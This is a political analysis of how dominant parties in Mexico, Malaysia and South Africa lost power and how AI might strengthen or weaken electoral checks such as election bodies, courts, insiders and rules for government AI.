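Statistics can expose suspicious counts too. Mexico assigns voters within a precinct to polling stations by surname, so turnout at neighbouring stations should be similar. Cantú (2014) looked for differences too large to be chance and found irregularities in the 2010 elections for governor in three states. Such tests can also raise false alarms. *The Quality of Vote Tallies* finds that overworked or less skilled officials caused the errors on tally sheets in five national elections in Mexico, and it finds no evidence of fraud. A losing party could use AI to find thousands of these mistakes and present them as proof of fraud.

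The US House already has a tool that shows how a bill would change existing law and returns an error when the result is uncertain. With similar software, a small opposition party or newspaper could find a clause hidden in a 500-page reform before the vote. This would be especially useful where legislators get only a day or two to read a bill.

### Who makes the decision

All these defences depend on somebody with the power to act on the evidence. North Carolina's supreme court struck down partisan maps in 2022, after experts compared them with simulated ones. Elections then changed the court's membership, and in 2023 the new majority reversed the earlier rulings, as the Brennan Center recounts. The legislature adopted partisan maps again that year, even though the simulations were just as good as before.

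In most of the cases from dominant-party regimes, the ruling party relied on its control over how elections were run. Malaysia's coalition could distort districts because it had taken the decision away from the election commission, and Mexico's PRI could alter tally sheets because it controlled the electoral councils. AI would have given either party better maps or more convincing forgeries, but not that control. Ruling parties got it through legislative majorities, the power to appoint and dismiss, and sometimes pressure on individuals.

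However, AI could make it easier for a ruling party to use an institution it has captured. In 1988 the PRI relied on governors and officials in hundreds of district councils to commit fraud, and some were much better at it than others. If a party-controlled commission counted votes with its own software, a few people could change the totals without leaving crossed-out numbers. They still could not change the signed copies that opposition representatives had taken from the polling stations.

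## How dominance ended in Mexico, Malaysia and South Africa

Opposition representatives in Mexico held signed copies of many tally sheets in 1988, but they could not make the government accept them. In 2000 the PRI lost the presidency, and the country's president, a PRI member, acknowledged the defeat the same night. By then the party had gradually given up control of the vote count, mostly through its own votes in Congress. In Malaysia, UMNO never gave up as much control, and it lost power partly because of investigators abroad. South Africa's ANC kept its majority for thirty years, even though it had faced independent courts and an independent election commission since the 1990s.

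### Mexico: from one governor to the presidency

After the 1988 election the PRI held 260 of the 500 seats in the lower house, well short of the two-thirds it needed to amend the constitution. President Carlos Salinas wanted to sell the banks back to private owners, which required an amendment, so he needed votes from the conservative PAN. In July 1989 the PAN won the governorship of Baja California, the first state the PRI had ever conceded. The PRI treated the supporters of Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas much less favorably, and they accused it of stealing the Michoacán legislative election held the same day.

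By 2000, opposition parties governed about a third of Mexico's states. That gave them budgets, public jobs and a record to show voters. Vicente Fox, the PAN's presidential candidate that year, had been governor of Guanajuato.

The PRI gave up control of national elections more slowly. According to LASA Forum, a 1990 reform modernised the voter register and created the Federal Electoral Institute (IFE), but left the institute under the interior ministry. In 1994, months after the Zapatista uprising in Chiapas, Congress gave councillors without party ties a majority on the institute's board. In 1996 it removed the interior minister from the board and strengthened the electoral courts. From then on, two-thirds of the lower house had to agree on the councillors, and no party held that many seats.

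The PRI also needed a new source of money, since its governments had sold off most state enterprises. In 1993 Salinas attended a dinner at which party leaders asked some thirty of Mexico's richest businessmen for about $25 million each. The plan became a scandal when newspapers found out. According to Greene, the party turned from private donors to public funding, which it had to share. The 1996 rules divided 30% of this funding equally between the parties and 70% according to their votes. If three parties had 50%, 30% and 20% of the vote, the largest would get 45% of the funding and the smallest 24%. This still favoured the PRI, but by much less than its old access to state resources had.

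The PRI probably lost its majority in Congress because of a less famous change. In 1993, Congress repealed a 1989 rule that automatically gave more than half the seats to the party that won the most districts, if it had at least 35% of the vote. In 1997 the PRI came first with 39% and won 239 of the 500 seats, so it would almost certainly have kept its majority under the old rule. The 1996 reform also capped each party's share of seats at eight percentage points above its share of the vote, a limit that became important again much later.

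Citizens also began to check the count themselves. In a quick count, observers report the results from a random sample of polling stations, and statisticians estimate the national result before officials announce it. The sample can be small. Suppose a party's support varies between polling stations with a standard deviation of 15 points. A sample of 500 stations then has a standard error of

15 / √500 ≈ 0.67 points

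so the estimate should fall within about 1.3 points of the true figure 95% of the time. Mexico had more than 90,000 polling stations in 1994, when Civic Alliance, a coalition of citizens' groups, organised such a count. It confirmed that the PRI's Ernesto Zedillo had won, although the group's observers also reported many places where people could not vote in secret. A quick count can expose officials who change the figures afterwards, as they did in 1988. It does nothing about stuffed ballot boxes or frightened voters.

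On 2 July 2000 the IFE had its own quick counts. Late that evening its president, José Woldenberg, announced that Fox was ahead, and within minutes Zedillo congratulated Fox on television. This left very little time for PRI politicians who might have wanted to dispute the result. Fox won by about six points. According to Greene, Fox and other opposition candidates had become acceptable to moderate voters, including the 35–40% of Mexicans who identified with no party.

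### Malaysia: a promise to investors and a scandal abroad

In March 2008 Malaysia's opposition parties won five of the thirteen state governments and denied the ruling coalition, Barisan Nasional, a two-thirds majority in parliament for the first time since 1969. The opposition lost Perak to defections within a year but kept Selangor and Penang, two of the richest states. Like the PAN in Mexico, it could now point to places it governed. Selangor's new government gave every household a monthly allowance of free water.

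Malaysia's opposition parties had reached many urban voters through news sites that the government had promised not to censor. To attract foreign technology companies to a zone near Kuala Lumpur, Mahathir guaranteed in the 1990s that Malaysia would not censor the internet. A 1998 law repeated the promise. The news site Malaysiakini opened the next year, without the permit that a printed newspaper needed. Police raided its office in 2003 and took its computers, but the site stayed online. After the 2008 election, Prime Minister Abdullah Badawi admitted that his coalition had badly underestimated the internet.

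A movement called Bersih, Malay for "clean", held street protests to press the election commission for reform. At its first large rally, in November 2007, protesters demanded an accurate voter register, indelible ink to stop people voting twice, and fair access to the media. The government declared the movement illegal before its second rally, in July 2011, and arrested more than 1,600 people. It then set up a parliamentary committee on electoral reform. In 2013 officials used indelible ink in a general election for the first time, although some voters washed it off the same day. Bersih never got the equal districts it wanted. It probably achieved more by bringing together Malaysians of different ethnic groups, whom the ruling coalition had long organised into separate parties, and by training volunteers to watch polling stations.

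The scandal over 1MDB, a state investment fund that Prime Minister Najib Razak had set up in 2009, then divided the ruling party. In July 2015 the Wall Street Journal and Sarawak Report, a website run from London, reported that almost $700 million had reached Najib's personal bank accounts, most of it shortly before the 2013 election. The government blocked Sarawak Report despite its promise not to censor the internet, and suspended two of The Edge group's newspapers. Najib denied wrongdoing. In January 2016 his new attorney general cleared him, saying the money was a gift from the Saudi royal family.

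Najib could replace Malaysia's attorney general, but not prosecutors in other countries. Switzerland opened a criminal investigation, Singapore shut two banks that had handled 1MDB's money, and in July 2016 the US Justice Department filed suits to recover assets. The department eventually alleged that more than $4.5 billion had been stolen. Its court papers described the role of "Malaysian Official 1", whom a minister in Najib's government identified as Najib.

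Polls before the 2018 election found that voters cared more about the cost of living than about 1MDB. The scandal may have done more damage by driving Mahathir and Muhyiddin Yassin out of UMNO, since they could appeal to rural Malays who distrusted the older opposition parties. Barisan Nasional's share of the vote fell to about 34%, and much of the rest went to PAS, an Islamist party. Unequal districts had given the coalition a majority of seats with 47% of the vote in 2013, but with 34% it won only 79 of the 222 seats.

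UMNO was back in office within 22 months of its defeat, without a new election. In early 2020 Muhyiddin took his party out of the new government and formed another with UMNO. By 2021 an UMNO politician was prime minister again.

### South Africa: thirty years of independent institutions

South Africa's constitution already provided most of the checks that Mexico's opposition spent decades bargaining for. Its proportional electoral system kept the ANC from turning 40% of the vote into a majority of seats. The constitution also created the Public Protector, who investigates misconduct in government.

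Thuli Madonsela held this post from 2009. Zuma appointed her, but he could not renew her seven-year term, and parliament needed a two-thirds vote to remove her. In 2014 she reported on public spending of about R246 million at Zuma's private home in Nkandla. The money was for security, but it also paid for a swimming pool, a cattle enclosure, a chicken run and an amphitheatre. She told him to repay a reasonable part of the cost of these features.

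Zuma refused to repay the money. His police minister concluded that he owed nothing and defended the swimming pool as a source of water for fighting fires. The ANC majority in parliament accepted his conclusion. Two opposition parties, the EFF and the DA, went to the Constitutional Court, which ruled unanimously in March 2016 that the Public Protector's orders are binding unless a court sets them aside. It also found that both Zuma and parliament had failed in their constitutional duties. Zuma then repaid R7.8 million.

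Madonsela's last major report, on the Gupta family, required Zuma to appoint a commission of inquiry led by a judge whom the chief justice would choose. Zuma fought this in court, lost, and appointed Raymond Zondo in January 2018. The ANC forced Zuma to resign the next month. From August 2018 South Africans could watch ministers, officials and businesspeople testify on television. (The office depends heavily on who holds it. Courts overturned several major reports by Madonsela's successor, and parliament removed her in 2023.)

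These institutions also contributed to the split that cost the ANC its majority. Zuma refused to keep testifying before the Zondo commission, and in 2021 the Constitutional Court sent him to prison for contempt. More than 300 people died in the unrest that followed. In 2023 he backed a new party, MK.

In May 2024 the ANC won 40.18% of the vote, down from 57.5% in 2019, and 159 of the 400 seats. It was 9.8 points short of half, and MK, Jacob Zuma's new party, won 14.6%. If about two-thirds of MK's voters would otherwise have chosen the ANC, Zuma's departure alone explains the lost majority. That is plausible, since the ANC's share in his home province fell from 54% to 17%. But its national vote had been declining since 2004, so his departure may only have made it lose its majority sooner.

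The municipal elections of 4 November 2026 were even worse for the ANC. According to allAfrica's *South Africa's ANC Hit by Worst-Ever Performance in Local Elections* (2026), the Electoral Commission's final tally gave the ANC just under 31%, down from 46% in 2021, and the DA just under 25%. Daily Maverick's *From 47.5% to 32.5%* (2026) gives higher figures for the ANC in both years and a lower one for the DA, 22.9%. The most likely reason is that the two counts include different ballots. South Africans vote for a ward councillor and a party list, and those outside the eight largest cities also vote for a district council. Including the district ballots gives more weight to small towns and rural areas, where the ANC is stronger. By either count, the ANC lost about 15 points in five years.

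MK is a less likely explanation for this second fall, because its own share also fell from its 2024 level, to about 10%. ABC News' *South Africa's ANC is humbled by its worst election results* (2026) points to water and electricity cuts, uncollected refuse and corruption. Turnout rose from 46% to 52%, so voters staying at home cannot fully explain the result. Steyn (2026) reports in *South Africa* that the ANC now controls 54 of the 213 municipal councils, down from 122. It remains the largest party, and its secretary-general called the result "catastrophic" and did not dispute it.

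The Electoral Commission helped make the result hard to dispute by letting parties and candidates follow result reports on their own devices (Mamabolo, 2026, *Conclusion of the 2026 Local Government Elections*). *Official Declaration of 2026 Local Government Elections Results* (Moepya, 2026) cites a survey in which 90% of voters considered the procedures free.

### Money, splits, the economy or institutions?

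Each of these defeats had several possible causes, and other dominant parties help to separate them:

| | Ruling party's access to money | Main split | Economy at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 2000 | Much reduced | 1987 | Growing by about 5% |
| Malaysia, 2018 | Oil income down, still rich | 2015–2016 | Growing by 5–6% |
| South Africa, 2024 | Party short of cash | 2023 | Growing by under 1% |
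| Taiwan, 2000 | Very rich | 1999 | Growing by about 6% |
| Japan, 1993 | Largely intact | 1993 | Slump |
| Botswana, 2024 | Diamond income collapsed | 2019 | Shrinking |
| Singapore, 2025 (won) | Intact | None of this size | Growing |

Taiwan is the best evidence that a split can defeat a rich party in a growing economy. James Soong, a popular former governor, left the Kuomintang when it chose another candidate for president in 2000. He won 37% of the vote and the Kuomintang's candidate 23%, so the opposition's Chen Shui-bian became president with 39%. In Japan, the Liberal Democratic Party lost power in 1993 almost entirely because of a split. Dozens of its legislators left in June. The party went into the July election with about 220 seats and won 223, but it no longer had a majority, and its opponents formed a government without it. It returned to office within a year.

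In Botswana, by contrast, former president Ian Khama turned against the ruling Botswana Democratic Party in 2019 and supported a new party, but the ruling party still won that year's election comfortably. It lost power in 2024 after 58 years, keeping only 4 of 61 elected seats. By then, falling diamond sales had cut public revenue and the economy was shrinking. Because these happened together, their effects on the result cannot be separated.

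South Africa fits Greene's theory about public money less well than Mexico does, because the state did not shrink. But the ANC itself did run short of money. After a law requiring parties to disclose large donations took effect in 2021, the party struggled to pay its staff, and a supplier took it to court over a bill of about R100 million for election posters.

Economic conditions are a poor explanation for when the PRI lost power in Mexico. It lost its majority two years after a deep recession, but lost the presidency when growth was strong. Malaysia's economy was also growing in 2018, although many voters felt poorer. Economic failure probably damages a party's reputation for years, so the party can lose after the economy has recovered.

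Splits are the most common feature of these cases, but ruling parties in Mexico and Botswana each survived one. A split does the most damage when the party is already weak enough for the politicians who leave to have a chance of winning. Weakness and splits therefore reinforce each other, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed to the end of a party's dominance.

Independent institutions were also not enough to end dominance on their own. South Africa had them, and the ANC would have lost much sooner if they had been. They affected how much a party could hide and whether it had to leave office once voters had turned against it. In Malaysia, Najib controlled most of the institutions that could have investigated him, and foreign prosecutors did part of the investigating instead. But they could not have helped if his government had refused to recognise the election result.

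Singapore's People's Action Party won its latest election in May 2025 with 66% of the vote and 87 of 97 elected seats. It has had no split like Malaysia's, no long economic failure and no loss of control over public housing and state investment companies. Each of these would predict the party's survival, so Singapore's case cannot show which matters most. Officials under the prime minister run the elections, but observers generally accept that the count is honest.

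### Why ruling parties accepted these limits

Incumbents usually accepted limits on their power because they wanted something in return. Salinas got the PAN's votes in Congress, and Mahathir hoped for foreign investment. The PRI also needed people to believe it had won fairly, and after 1988 many Mexicans did not. In 1994 the Zapatistas showed that some opponents would take up arms. Magaloni argues that the PRI handed control of elections to an independent body when its opponents could credibly threaten unrest over a stolen result and its leaders thought they could still win a fair election. The PRI won the presidency once more, in 1994.

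The ANC accepted limits on its power before it had ever governed. It negotiated the end of apartheid with the National Party, which expected to be a permanent minority and wanted courts and proportional representation to protect it. In 1996 the ANC held 63% of the seats in the assembly that wrote the constitution, just short of the two-thirds it needed to pass it alone. Many ANC leaders also had their own reasons to want a bill of rights, having been imprisoned by a state without one. In *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg calls strong courts a form of insurance for parties that expect to be in opposition.

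If parties accept these institutions only when they are already weak, that weakness, rather than the institutions, may explain their defeat. This is partly true of Mexico, where the reforms followed the PRI's troubles. But the reforms also had an effect of their own, since the PRI's 39% would have been enough under the repealed seat rule. South Africa offers clearer evidence that the institutions mattered, because the ANC accepted limits on its power near the height of its popularity and they still restrained it twenty years later. Incumbents seem to underestimate such limits because they start to bind long after the benefits arrive.

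### Morena and the return of a large majority

Andrés Manuel López Obrador's party, Morena, won power through Mexico's institutions and is now straining them. It took the presidency in 2018 and kept it in 2024 under Claudia Sheinbaum. Two elections and eight years in office are too few to meet Greene's definition of dominance, but Morena governs 24 of the 32 states, according to Americas Quarterly's *Mexico’s Weak Opposition—and Morena’s Hidden Fragility*. The Los Angeles Times' 2023 article *One party has governed Mexico’s biggest state for a century* quotes analysts who said that Morena won its elections without the kind of vote-rigging the PRI had used.

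Morena's power to change the constitution is more controversial. In 2024 it and two small allies won a majority of the vote but not two-thirds of it. Saavedra Herrera (2026), in *Bargaining Among Partners*, explains how they got two-thirds of the lower house anyway. The eight-point limit from 1996 applies to each party, and the allies could decide which of them each joint candidate belonged to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three allied parties win 40%, 8% and 7% of the vote:

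| | Share of votes | Most seats the limit allows |
|---|---|---|
| Large party | 40% | 48% |
| First ally | 8% | 16% |
| Second ally | 7% | 15% |
| Limit applied to each party | 55% | 79% |
| Limit applied to the coalition | 55% | 63% |

The coalition reaches two-thirds only if the limit is applied in the first way. The electoral authorities accepted this method in 2024 over the opposition's objections, and earlier coalitions had also benefited from it. In the Senate, where the limit does not apply, the coalition was three votes short of two-thirds and won over senators from other parties.

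In September 2024, Mexico's ruling coalition used its majority to pass a reform replacing about 7,000 judges with elected ones. An amendment the next month barred courts from reviewing constitutional amendments. López Obrador had accused the old judges of belonging to a "mafia of power" that served the rich, and supporters argued that elected judges would answer to ordinary people. Critics replied that the coalition would end up choosing the judges who were supposed to restrain it.

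Only about 13% of voters took part in Mexico's first judicial elections, on 1 June 2025. Parties could not campaign, but local officials and party factions gave out slips listing whom to vote for. The Week's *Election observers at the OAS voice serious concerns* (2025) reports that observers from the Organization of American States noted that all nine winners of Supreme Court seats had appeared on such lists. More than 10% of ballots were blank or invalid. Judges aligned with Morena now dominate the Supreme Court, and party loyalists control the tribunal that can dismiss judges and the court that decides federal election disputes, according to WLRN's *In Mexico, thousands ran for office, few voted* (2025). Sheinbaum called the vote a great success, while critics cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Sheinbaum calls Mexico’s judicial election ‘extraordinary’ despite turnout of less than 13%* (2025)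 called it a power grab.

A year later her government changed the system without admitting that it had failed. A decree of 2 June 2026 postponed the next judicial election from 2027 to 2028, which Sheinbaum presented as a way to avoid a clash with the congressional elections. According to Garrigues' *Mexico* (2026), evaluation committees now pick the four best-rated candidates for each post, and a public draw reduces them to two. This may improve the judges' qualifications. But the president, Congress and the Supreme Court still each nominate candidates, and Morena or its allies dominate all three.

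Sheinbaum has had less success with the rules for electing Congress. In March 2026 the lower house voted 259 to 234 for her plan to cut party funding and redesign the list seats, far short of the two-thirds it needed, because Morena's allies did not support it. She says such cuts would save public money and reduce the power of party leaders. Saavedra Herrera points out that the only reform the allies blocked outright was the one that threatened their own seats and funding. They are a real check on Morena, but they voted for the judicial reform and act to protect themselves rather than the opposition.

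A narrower amendment in April 2026 capped the pay of electoral officials. Another, in June, made foreign interference a ground for annulling an election. Mexico has no law defining such interference, and Saavedra Herrera writes that the clause cannot apply to the 2027 vote. But if the term remains vague, a court sympathetic to the ruling party could later use the clause to annul a challenger's victory.

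In November 2026 the dispute returned to the eight-point limit. El Imparcial's *Exigen al INE cambiar reparto de plurinominales para 2027* (2026) reports that two former councillors, Jacqueline Peschard and Woldenberg, who had announced the PRI's defeat in 2000, asked the IFE's successor, the National Electoral Institute (INE), to apply the limit to whole coalitions in 2027. On 30 November the INE approved its allocation rules by nine votes to one in a video meeting. The dissenting councillor, Martín Faz, objected to the gap between votes and seats, according to Aristegui Noticias' *9-1 y por Zoom* (2026). El Financiero's *INE aprueba criterios para diputaciones plurinominales; oposición acusa servilismo a Morena* (2026) reports that opposition parties occupied the INE's building and accused the institute of serving Morena, and that the councillors replied that they would not give in to threats.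 Sheinbaum says the attacks on the INE are meant to cast doubt on the 2027 election, according to The Rio Times' *Mexico’s Leader Fights Doubt Over 2027 Vote* (2026).

Her government has a reasonable point about this rule, which is older than Morena and would have looked partisan to change shortly before an election. The critics' case against the system as a whole is stronger. The Supreme Court struck down López Obrador's earlier attempt to change the electoral laws, but judges close to the governing party have since replaced that court. The two-thirds rule for choosing election councillors once forced parties to agree, but it no longer does so when one coalition has two-thirds of the seats, as Fidesz's majority showed in Hungary. Morena's cash payments to pensioners and students win votes as any popular policy does. Its changes to the courts come much closer to entrenchment, because they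 make it harder for a party that loses unfairly to get a fair hearing.

Luis Rubio, writing in Americas Quarterly, thinks Morena is more fragile than it looks. It lacks the PRI's local organisations and internal discipline, and depends on social spending that Mexico may not be able to afford. In June 2027 Mexicans will elect all 500 members of the lower house and 17 governors. The INE should have a new president by then. The lower house is due to choose one by late January, after a legal challenge from the PAN delayed the process.

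## Whether the same checks would work against an incumbent with AI

Mexico's National Electoral Institute (INE) is one of the few election authorities that already rely on AI. Mexican parties must report their campaign spending every 72 hours. Staff used to check the reports by hand and could not finish before people voted. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Political Finance Oversight*, a study by Power and Jeong for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, describes how the institute checks them now. One tool matches payments against what the parties declared. Another, called Maria, compares suppliers' tax receipts with a national list of election suppliers.

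AI can help both a ruling party and the institutions that restrain it. The checks that ended dominance in Mexico, Malaysia and South Africa depended on people who could refuse an order, records that outsiders could obtain, enough time to react, and money that the incumbent did not control. AI affects each of these differently.

### Election bodies

An election body gains a great deal from AI if it is independent and has money. In Britain, four researchers spent two years classifying the parties' invoices from the 2019 election. A tool trained on their results classified the 2024 invoices in less than a week. But academics built that tool, and the Electoral Commission can still take up to a year to publish full spending returns, partly because parties don't have to file them online.

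These tools also need specialists and constant maintenance, so budget cuts can weaken them. The electoral reform that Mexico's Congress rejected in March 2026 would have cut election spending by 25%, including the INE's own funds, according to the Associated Press (2026). Election authorities can get help from abroad. Tech Policy Press reports that International IDEA has held training and discussions on AI with authorities from more than 70 countries, paid for in part by a fund that Microsoft and OpenAI set up. No incumbent controls that money, but it comes from companies that may want to sell AI to the authorities.

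India's revision of its voter lists in 2025 and 2026 shows what can go wrong. The Election Commission of India used software to compare voters' filings with the 2002 lists. The Reporters' Collective, an Indian investigative outlet, found that the software flagged 13.1 million voters in West Bengal (17% of the total) and 23.5 million in Madhya Pradesh (41%). The commission had issued no written instructions for using the software.

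The software could flag someone just for a different spelling of a name, for having a parent less than 15 or more than 45 years older, or for sharing one ancestor with more than six other voters. The Straits Times (2026) calls it AI-based, but ordinary programs can apply rules this simple. The commission had also used computers to translate most of West Bengal's old lists from Bengali into English, and translation alone can change a spelling.

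Local officers had to approve the notices to these voters. According to The Reporters' Collective, each officer had about two weeks to sign tens of thousands of them. An officer who signed 20,000 notices in fourteen ten-hour days would have had about 25 seconds for each. Officers could still refuse in principle, but they had too little time to judge which notices they should refuse.

OpenSecrets, an American group that tracks political money, has a similar problem with donors whose names appear under several spellings. Power and Jeong write that its software merges two records only when the match is clear, and sends the other cases to a member of staff. In India, voters had to produce documents to settle the doubtful cases.

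India's commission is formally independent, but the government has a majority on the panel that chooses its members. Critics accuse the commission of bias against certain communities. The errors alone don't prove bias, but a commission that wanted to remove opposition voters could use the same method.

### Courts and ombudsmen

India's Supreme Court did intervene. In February 2026 Justice Joymalya Bagchi pointed out that people were getting notices because a record left out "Kumar", a common middle name (Jain 2026, *Justice Bagchi Expresses Reservations About ECI Software*). Later that month the Supreme Court of India (2026) described a "trust deficit" between the Election Commission and West Bengal's state government, which an opposition party ran. The court proposed that judicial officers decide the disputed cases.

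*Can't Interfere with Poll Results* (Roy, 2026) reports that, by the commission's account, those officers rejected 47% of the cases. If they accepted the rest, about half of the flagged people whose cases they decided belonged on the list. The election went ahead in the meantime. A week after the results, a lawyer told the court that disputed deletions exceeded the winning margin in at least 31 constituencies, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Deleted voters outnumber victory margins, petitioners argue*. Nobody knows how those people would have voted. On 25 August the judges were still asking whether they could order fresh elections (Jain, 2026, *Can We Direct Fresh Elections?*).

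The court had the evidence and was willing to act, but the software had produced disputes faster than judges could settle them before the vote. AI can speed up some of a court's own work, but judges still have to hear both sides. According to the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a tool that drafts judgments counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act and will need extra safeguards, but one that transcribes hearings or puts evidence in date order does not.

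An ombudsman such as Thuli Madonsela depends more on documents and witnesses than on speed. When AI does the work of officials, there are fewer witnesses, but the documents could be better if the law requires government systems to record the instructions they are given.

### News outlets and opposition-run governments

AI lets a small newsroom search a million leaked documents, which makes investigative reporting cheaper. It can also help collect evidence without leaks. Volunteers for the Irish organisation Who Targets Me install a browser extension that records the political adverts they see, and the group is testing AI to sort them. But the findings have to reach voters, and a government with influence over platforms and chatbots can make that harder. News outlets also lose income if readers get answers from a chatbot instead of visiting their sites.

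Opposition-run states and cities will probably be at least as useful to challengers as they were before AI, since AI can help a city with few planners and lawyers do more. West Bengal's government had the staff and lawyers to fight the election commission in the Supreme Court, which individual voters could hardly have done. But a national government that collects most of the taxes can already withhold money from states and cities, and this problem would get worse if tax revenue came less from local wages and more from a few national AI companies.

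### Public money and insiders

Limits on the partisan use of public money depend on invoices and bank records, and tools like Maria make these much easier to check. The limits are less effective against AI work that nobody pays for. If a minister's aide asks the ministry's AI to plan a rally, there is no supplier or receipt. A friendly AI company could also give the ruling party better service than its opponents get, and an auditor would struggle to put a price on the difference.

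AI most clearly weakens the check from insiders, because fewer officials need to see an illegal order. Senior politicians can still leave the party, but they may have less to reveal, since a leader who gives his orders to software has less need to tell them.

| Check | What it depended on | Effect of AI | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election bodies | Independent members, budget, staff | Stronger if independent, dangerous if not | Faster audits, but also mass removal of voters |
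| Courts and ombudsmen | Secure posts, documents, time | Weaker before elections | Software can create disputes faster than judges settle them |
| Independent media | Leaks, income, an audience | Better reporting, weaker reach | Cheap analysis, but platforms and chatbots control access |
| Opposition-run governments | Own budgets and staff | Mostly intact | Small administrations can do more |
| Limits on public money | Invoices, auditors | Stronger for cash, weaker for services | AI work may leave no receipt |
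| Insiders | Officials who refuse, politicians who can leave | Weaker for officials, mostly intact for politicians | Fewer people see the orders |

These are judgments about whether AI would strengthen or weaken each check, not measurements, because no dominant party has yet lost or kept power because of AI's effect on one of them.

### Rules for government AI

Several proposals try to restore the checks that AI takes away. Forethought wants limits on what anyone may instruct government AI to do. The AI should follow the law, serve only the official purpose of the institution that uses it, and refuse to work for the political benefit of a person or party. It would then refuse the kind of order that Themba Maseko refused in South Africa.

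Such a rule is hard to apply. Suppose a ministry's AI writes to every pensioner three weeks before an election to say that pensions have gone up. This is useful public information and also good campaigning, and somebody has to decide which counts. Forethought considers three ways to settle unclear cases and finds a danger in each:

- The AI could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, but that would give the writer too much power.
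- It could follow the rulings of a committee or court. But if AI systems obeyed every ruling, that body could seize power itself. Courts can't do this today because people would ignore an absurd judgment.
- It could interpret the rules itself, but it might then accept a loophole that nobody had foreseen.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers test systems on as many difficult cases as possible beforehand. A cruder rule would probably work better for elections. Since 2007, Mexico's constitution has banned most government publicity during campaigns, regardless of its content, so nobody has to judge the motive behind each letter.

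Logs would restore the records that investigators need. In the South African case against cadre deployment, for example, a full log of ministers' instructions to an AI system could have supplied the evidence that the committee's minutes lacked. It also matters who keeps the logs, and Forethought recommends sharing them with several trusted bodies outside the project that runs the AI, including auditors and legislators from all major parties. It also suggests storing a digital fingerprint of each model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model's files. Opposition parties could keep a copy of the fingerprint, much as Mexico's opposition kept copies of tally sheets in 1988, and use it to check that a ministry was still using the system they had inspected.

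The same proposals include AI that alerts independent people when someone asks it to help with a coup. Such AI might replace some human whistleblowers, but unfairly withheld permits are much harder to recognise than a coup.

### Several suppliers, and AI for the opposition

If a government buys AI from several independent companies, one company's hidden bias or loyalty can't spread to every ministry. But having several suppliers also makes it easier for the government to drop one that refuses an order, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. A company's refusal therefore restrains a government only if competing suppliers would also refuse the order, which probably requires a law.

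Sania and colleagues studied six government systems and found that central systems under executive control often escaped formal oversight, while systems split between many organisations made it unclear who was responsible. A country that uses several suppliers therefore still needs one named official who answers for each decision.

Giving legislatures, courts and opposition parties access to good AI would restore some of the time they lose. Forethought thinks AI for strategy and campaigning should be public wherever possible, and that where it isn't, people from several parties should get the same access as the head of state. Access to the same model isn't enough if the government can afford to run ten thousand copies and the opposition only ten. A parliament could pay for parties' computing power the way many countries already fund parties, giving each a fixed share and dividing the rest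 according to votes.

A public register of automated decisions would help people notice a problem early. The EU's AI Act will require public authorities to register the high-risk systems they use, though police and migration entries go into a section that the public can't see. To be useful against a ruling party, a register would also need to list the rules each system applies and the number of people it flags in each district. The Reporters' Collective found that India's commission activated a second program midway through its revision without telling citizens. The commission had also brought back software for finding duplicate voters that it had told the Supreme Court was too defective to use, and dropped the field checks that its own manual required.

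### What the EU's election rules cover

The AI Act is the most detailed attempt so far to regulate AI in elections. It counts a system as high-risk if its maker intends it "for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or how people vote. European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) explains that, under draft guidelines from May 2026, a system is high-risk only if voters are also directly exposed to its output. The same test applies whether a party, an agency or a campaign group uses the system.

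| High-risk under the draft guidelines | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Choosing which voters see a political advert | Scheduling rallies and volunteers |
| A chatbot that argues for a candidate | Drafting campaign material that the party reviews and publishes |
| An app that recommends a party to a voter | Predicting which past donors will give again |
| | Scanning and counting ballots |

The programs that made Fidesz's videos would probably not be high-risk by this test, because party staff chose what to publish. A separate duty to disclose deepfakes has applied since August 2026, four months after Hungary voted. Software that decides who gets welfare can count as high-risk under another part of the Act.

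The European Partnership for Democracy wants the guidelines to cover voter analysis that directly feeds a campaign's targeting, which seems right. It also wants them to leave out systems that verify who is eligible to vote, because these are administrative and not meant to change the result. What happened in West Bengal is a strong argument against that exclusion. A ruling party doesn't need to persuade opposition voters if software can remove them from the list, and it can always call the purpose administrative.

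The high-risk rules for elections were due in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, after the French presidential election and probably after Poland's next parliamentary election. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. A party could therefore launch a persuasion chatbot in November 2027 and use it for years without following the rules, as long as it avoided major changes.

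### Could the rules hurt challengers more?

Restrictions on campaign technology can easily favour the party in power. A new party that builds a chatbot to argue for its candidates has to meet the high-risk requirements, while the government can answer questions about pensions through its benefits app and never mention an election. The draft guidelines also exclude general chatbots that refuse to give voting advice, which gives companies a reason to make theirs refuse. Voters who have heard little about a new party would then lose an easy way to compare it with the incumbent.

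But a restriction can also help challengers, as the end of political advertising on Meta and Google probably did in Hungary. The effect depends on which side uses the restricted resource more. Paid advertising and government data mostly help the incumbent, while cheap drafting and translation tools are worth more to a small party. The strictest rules should therefore apply to governments, and much lighter ones to parties that don't control any ministry.

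### If the incumbent can repeal them

An incumbent with a large majority can change the law. In March 2023 India's Supreme Court ruled that the chief justice would sit on the panel that chooses election commissioners until parliament passed a law on the subject. That December parliament passed a law that replaced the chief justice with a minister chosen by the prime minister. Mahathir did something similar to Malaysia's courts in 1988.

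Some checks have survived hostile majorities. Mexico's governing party has tried three times since 2022 to remake the INE or the electoral system, and a different obstacle stopped it each time. According to Harrison's *After Sheinbaum's Electoral Reform Stalls, What Comes Next?*, the first plan failed in Congress in 2022, and the Supreme Court largely struck down the second. In 2026 the party's allies blocked the third. The political scientist Georgina de la Fuente told the Associated Press that small parties "are not going to put their survival at risk." Now that the court has changed, the allies' self-interest is probably the strongest of the three obstacles.

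In South Africa, the ANC could not remove the Public Protector without a two-thirds vote. In Malaysia, Najib had no power over American and Swiss prosecutors. These checks survived because the ruling party's majority was too small, its own members would have lost something, or the check was in another country.

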